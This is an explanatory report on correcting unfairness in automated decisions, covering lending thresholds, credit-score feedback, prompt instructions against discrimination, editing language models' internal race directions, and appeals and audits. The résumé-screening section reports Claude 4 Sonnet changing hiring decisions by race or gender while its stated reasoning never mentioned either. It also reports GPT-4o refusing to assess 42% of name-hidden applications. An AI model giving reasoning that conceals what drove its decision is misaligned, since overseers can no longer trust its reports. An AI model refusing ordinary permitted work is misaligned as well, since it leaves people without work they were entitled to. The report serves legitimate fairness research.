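When one threshold applied to everyone, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have. The study counted anyone who fell 90 days behind on any debt as a defaulter. That is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan, so how the rules rank is more informative than the exact percentages.

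Separate thresholds for racial groups are open to legal objection because the lender must use each applicant's race in the decision, which is disparate treatment under US law. Separate thresholds for income groups would face fewer legal obstacles in the US.

Hardt and colleagues themselves raise another objection, a statistical one. They construct two cases in which scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same statistics. In one, the score uses group membership directly, while in the other it uses only a trait such as wealth, which differs between the groups and determines who repays. Many people would want to correct the profiling in the first case but would disagree about whether to correct the wealth-based score, and no test of error rates can distinguish the two cases.

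### One higher threshold for everyone

Raising a single threshold for everyone reduces false positives without using anyone's race. Suppose a system flags people for investigation, and scores in every group follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. People who should not be flagged score 0.5 on average in group A and 0 in group B, while true cases average 2 in both.

| Threshold | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | True cases missed |
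|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 7% | 2% | 50% |

The gap falls from 15 percentage points to 4, but the ratio of A's rate to B's rises from about two to about three. The change also causes the system to miss half the true cases. UK police chiefs accepted a similar trade-off for face searches in 2024 and reversed the decision a month later.

### How much accuracy fairness costs

The lender in Hardt and colleagues' study gave up between 7% and 30% of its profit to meet a fairness rule. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss of accuracy in projects on mental health outreach, housing inspections, school dropout and classroom crowdfunding. Each programme could serve only a fixed number of people or cases. The researchers adjusted the thresholds so that the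 programme found the same share of true cases in each group, and the share of correct selections barely changed.

Capacity limits help to explain the difference. If a programme has 100 places, the last person admitted from one group may have a 41% chance of needing help, and the first person left out of another group a 39% chance. If the programme swaps ten such pairs, it reaches on average 0.2 fewer people who need help. The lender, by contrast, has to approve many people whose chance of repaying is well below its break-even point of 82% to equalise selection rates.

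Adjusting thresholds can do significant harm even when the number of places is fixed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues held the number of detained defendants constant and estimated that equalising false positive rates would increase violent crime by 7%. Base rates of violent reoffending differed between the groups, so equalising false positive rates required very different thresholds. A rule that equalises the share of true cases found may need a much smaller adjustment.

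A biased label can also make a correction appear to reduce accuracy more than it does, as with the health algorithm that predicted spending. Rodolfa and colleagues' results are good evidence that a public agency should test whether a correction can improve fairness with little loss of accuracy before assuming that it can't. The results are much weaker evidence about lenders, and the adjustment still uses group membership.

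### When more lending lowers credit scores

A rule that gives a group more loans can also harm it later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and one who defaults loses 150. If p is the average chance of repayment among a group's borrowers, then

change in the group's average score = share who get loans × [75p − 150(1 − p)].

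The average score falls when p is below two thirds. More generally, it falls when p is below loss/(gain + loss), where gain is the number of points added for repaying and loss is the number subtracted for defaulting.

Suppose 20% of a group have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 70% chance and the other half have a 40% chance. The lender starts with the safest applicants.

| Share of the group given loans | Borrowers who repay | Change in average score |
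|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 50% | 78% | +12.8 |
| 70% | 67% | +0.8 |
| 80% | 64% | −5.3 |

Liu and colleagues show that requiring either equal selection rates or equal opportunity can raise or lower a group's scores, depending on how much the requirement increases lending. For example, a lender that accepts only types of borrower with a repayment rate of at least 80% might lend to 20% of a group. Requiring it to lend to 50% would help the group as a whole, but requiring it to lend to 80% would harm the group.

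The model covers one round of loans and counts only credit scores, so it leaves out what people gain from a house or a car. It also assumes the lender knows the true chances of repayment. If the lender underestimates a group's chances, extra loans are more likely to help, as they would for some of the minority applicants in Blattner and Nelson's study.

### Telling a language model not to discriminate

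The cheapest correction for a language model is a sentence in the prompt. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tried this on Claude 2.0 with 70 invented decisions, from job offers to visas. Their score for a group is

log[p/(1 − p)] for the group − log[p/(1 − p)] for a white man of 60,

where p is the probability that the model answers yes. Without instructions, the model favoured women and people who were not white, and disfavoured older people. Telling it that discrimination was illegal, or to imagine the profile without protected traits, reduced the average score to about 0.15. If the model approved the white man half the time, that would mean approving the other person 54% of the time. The answers still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instruction had not made them arbitrary.

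Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such instructions worked only in simple prompts. They gave models real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination. In a bare prompt, the average racial gap was under 2 percentage points in all seven models tested. When the prompt also included the name of a company, such as Meta, and text about its culture from its careers page, the gap grew to between 7 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to almost 12 in one open model.

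The gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones, and women over men. Meta's page included language about diversity, but deleting it made little difference. The prompts lacked a detailed job description, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear racial gap in newer models, but they used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with such prompts.

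The closest replication in 2026 is *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues), which had five models score 60 résumés in Japanese under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the models were instructed to ignore the name and gender, the gap was 0.14 points, which was not a statistically significant reduction. The study tried only one wording of the instruction, so another may work better.

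### Asking for reasons and removing names

Asking a model to explain its reasoning before deciding has had mixed effects. In Karvonen and Marks's tests with details about Meta in the prompt, having the commercial models write a sentence or two of reasoning reduced their average racial gap to between 0 and 4 points. When the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gap was between 5 and 8 points. The explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

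In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to judge résumés written for jobs in Singapore, with and without giving a short explanation. When the models explained their judgments, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons. The gap shrank in some models and grew in others, so an employer would have to test the model it uses.

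These résumés had no names, but the models could still identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, or even from languages alone. Résumés with signs of a Chinese or white man tended to rank highest, and those suggesting a Malay or Indian woman lowest. In a further test on four models, the Chinese version won most often even when the résumés differed only in the stated language and the job did not require that language, so any useful skills that hobbies might suggest could not explain that result.

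Removing names works well only if the name is the main clue to a person's group. The gender gap that Hoffstedde and colleagues found almost disappeared when software hid the name, but this was bound to happen because the applications differed only in the name. GPT-4o also refused to assess 42% of the applications with hidden names.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) varied the name, title, pronouns and descriptive words in 2,484 résumés. Five older models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest came from words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which would remain if the name were removed. The researchers chose these words to fit stereotypes, so the split could differ in real applications.

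### Editing a model's internal representation of race

Karvonen and Marks also changed the models themselves while they ran. They averaged the vectors with which a model represents text internally, once for texts about Black people and once for texts about white people, and took the difference, after rescaling, as a "race direction" u. They then moved every vector v to the midpoint b along that direction:

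edited v = v − (v·u − b)u.

If texts about Black people average 4 along the direction and texts about white people average 2, every text gets the value 3, and the rest of its vector stays the same. The researchers did this in every layer, for race and gender together. They took the directions from Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios, not from résumés.

The table shows average gaps in interview rates before and after the edit, calculated from the study's published results. A positive number means that Black applicants or women had the higher rate. In the college test, the only sign of race was an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly white university.

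| Model | Race, Meta prompt | Gender, Meta prompt | Race, selective General Motors prompt | Race, college only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 |

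Averaged over the four warnings, every gap after the edit is below 2.5 points, but with one warning Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. The college result is the most impressive, because removing names would not have helped there. On a general knowledge test, the edit lowered the scores of three of the models by about 1 percentage point or less, and that of Gemma-3 12B by 3.7.

The edit also changed how many applicants the models accepted. With the Meta prompt, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and 67% of both after it. Mistral accepted 34% of white and 46% of Black applicants before, and 33% of both after, so nearly all of the change came from rejecting more Black applicants. An employer would have to check the acceptance rate after such an edit as well as the gap between groups.

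The method requires access to a model's internals, which most customers of commercial models lack. Later studies have used related methods but have not repeated the test. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used some of the same résumés and changed hiring rates by shifting a direction for expertise, which supports the idea that such directions influence decisions. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) shifts race and gender directions to test a model for bias rather than to correct it.

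An edit can change a model's output without removing the information it targets. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this for gender in Llama-2-7B, an old model. After one common edit, the model's next word favoured the intended gender 93% of the time, but a new classifier could still recover the original gender from the internal vectors 99% of the time. The paper's own method lowered recovery of gender to 63%, from 78% in the unedited model, but also lowered recovery of a person's profession by 6.7 points. Karvonen and Marks judged their edit by hiring decisions, so any information that remained might still affect a different task.

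### Referral, appeals and monitoring

A system can also leave uncertain cases to people. A lender might approve anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90%, refuse anyone below 60% and have staff examine the rest. This can widen gaps between groups if the model makes high-confidence errors about one of them. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that letting models decline to predict raised average accuracy on five datasets but often increased the differences in accuracy between groups, and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-served group.

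The benefit also depends on whether people catch the errors. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment mostly followed biased advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from a child maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for a period. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one. They had other information about the family, which someone shown only a score and a recommendation would lack.

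Appeals correct mistakes only for people who appeal. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 10% of eligible people in both a richer and a poorer group, and four in five appeals succeed. If 40% of those refused in the richer group appeal, but only 10% in the poorer group do, the rate of wrongful refusal falls to 6.8% in the richer group and 9.2% in the poorer one. Appeals failed badly in Michigan, where the unemployment agency's software accused thousands of people of fraud from 2013 to 2015. Many missed the notices, which went to online accounts they no longer checked. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone, it found that 93% involved no fraud. It could have found this much sooner by reviewing a random sample, without waiting for anyone to appeal.

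Regular checks after release can find gaps that earlier tests missed, as Amsterdam's trial on real welfare applications did. These checks require data on race or class and on outcomes, and a lender may wait two years to learn who defaults. The best evidence that publishing such checks changes products comes from face analysis. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies from *Gender Shades* about a year after that study. The companies' error rates for dark-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not tested, misjudged the sex of 31% and 23% of dark-skinned women.
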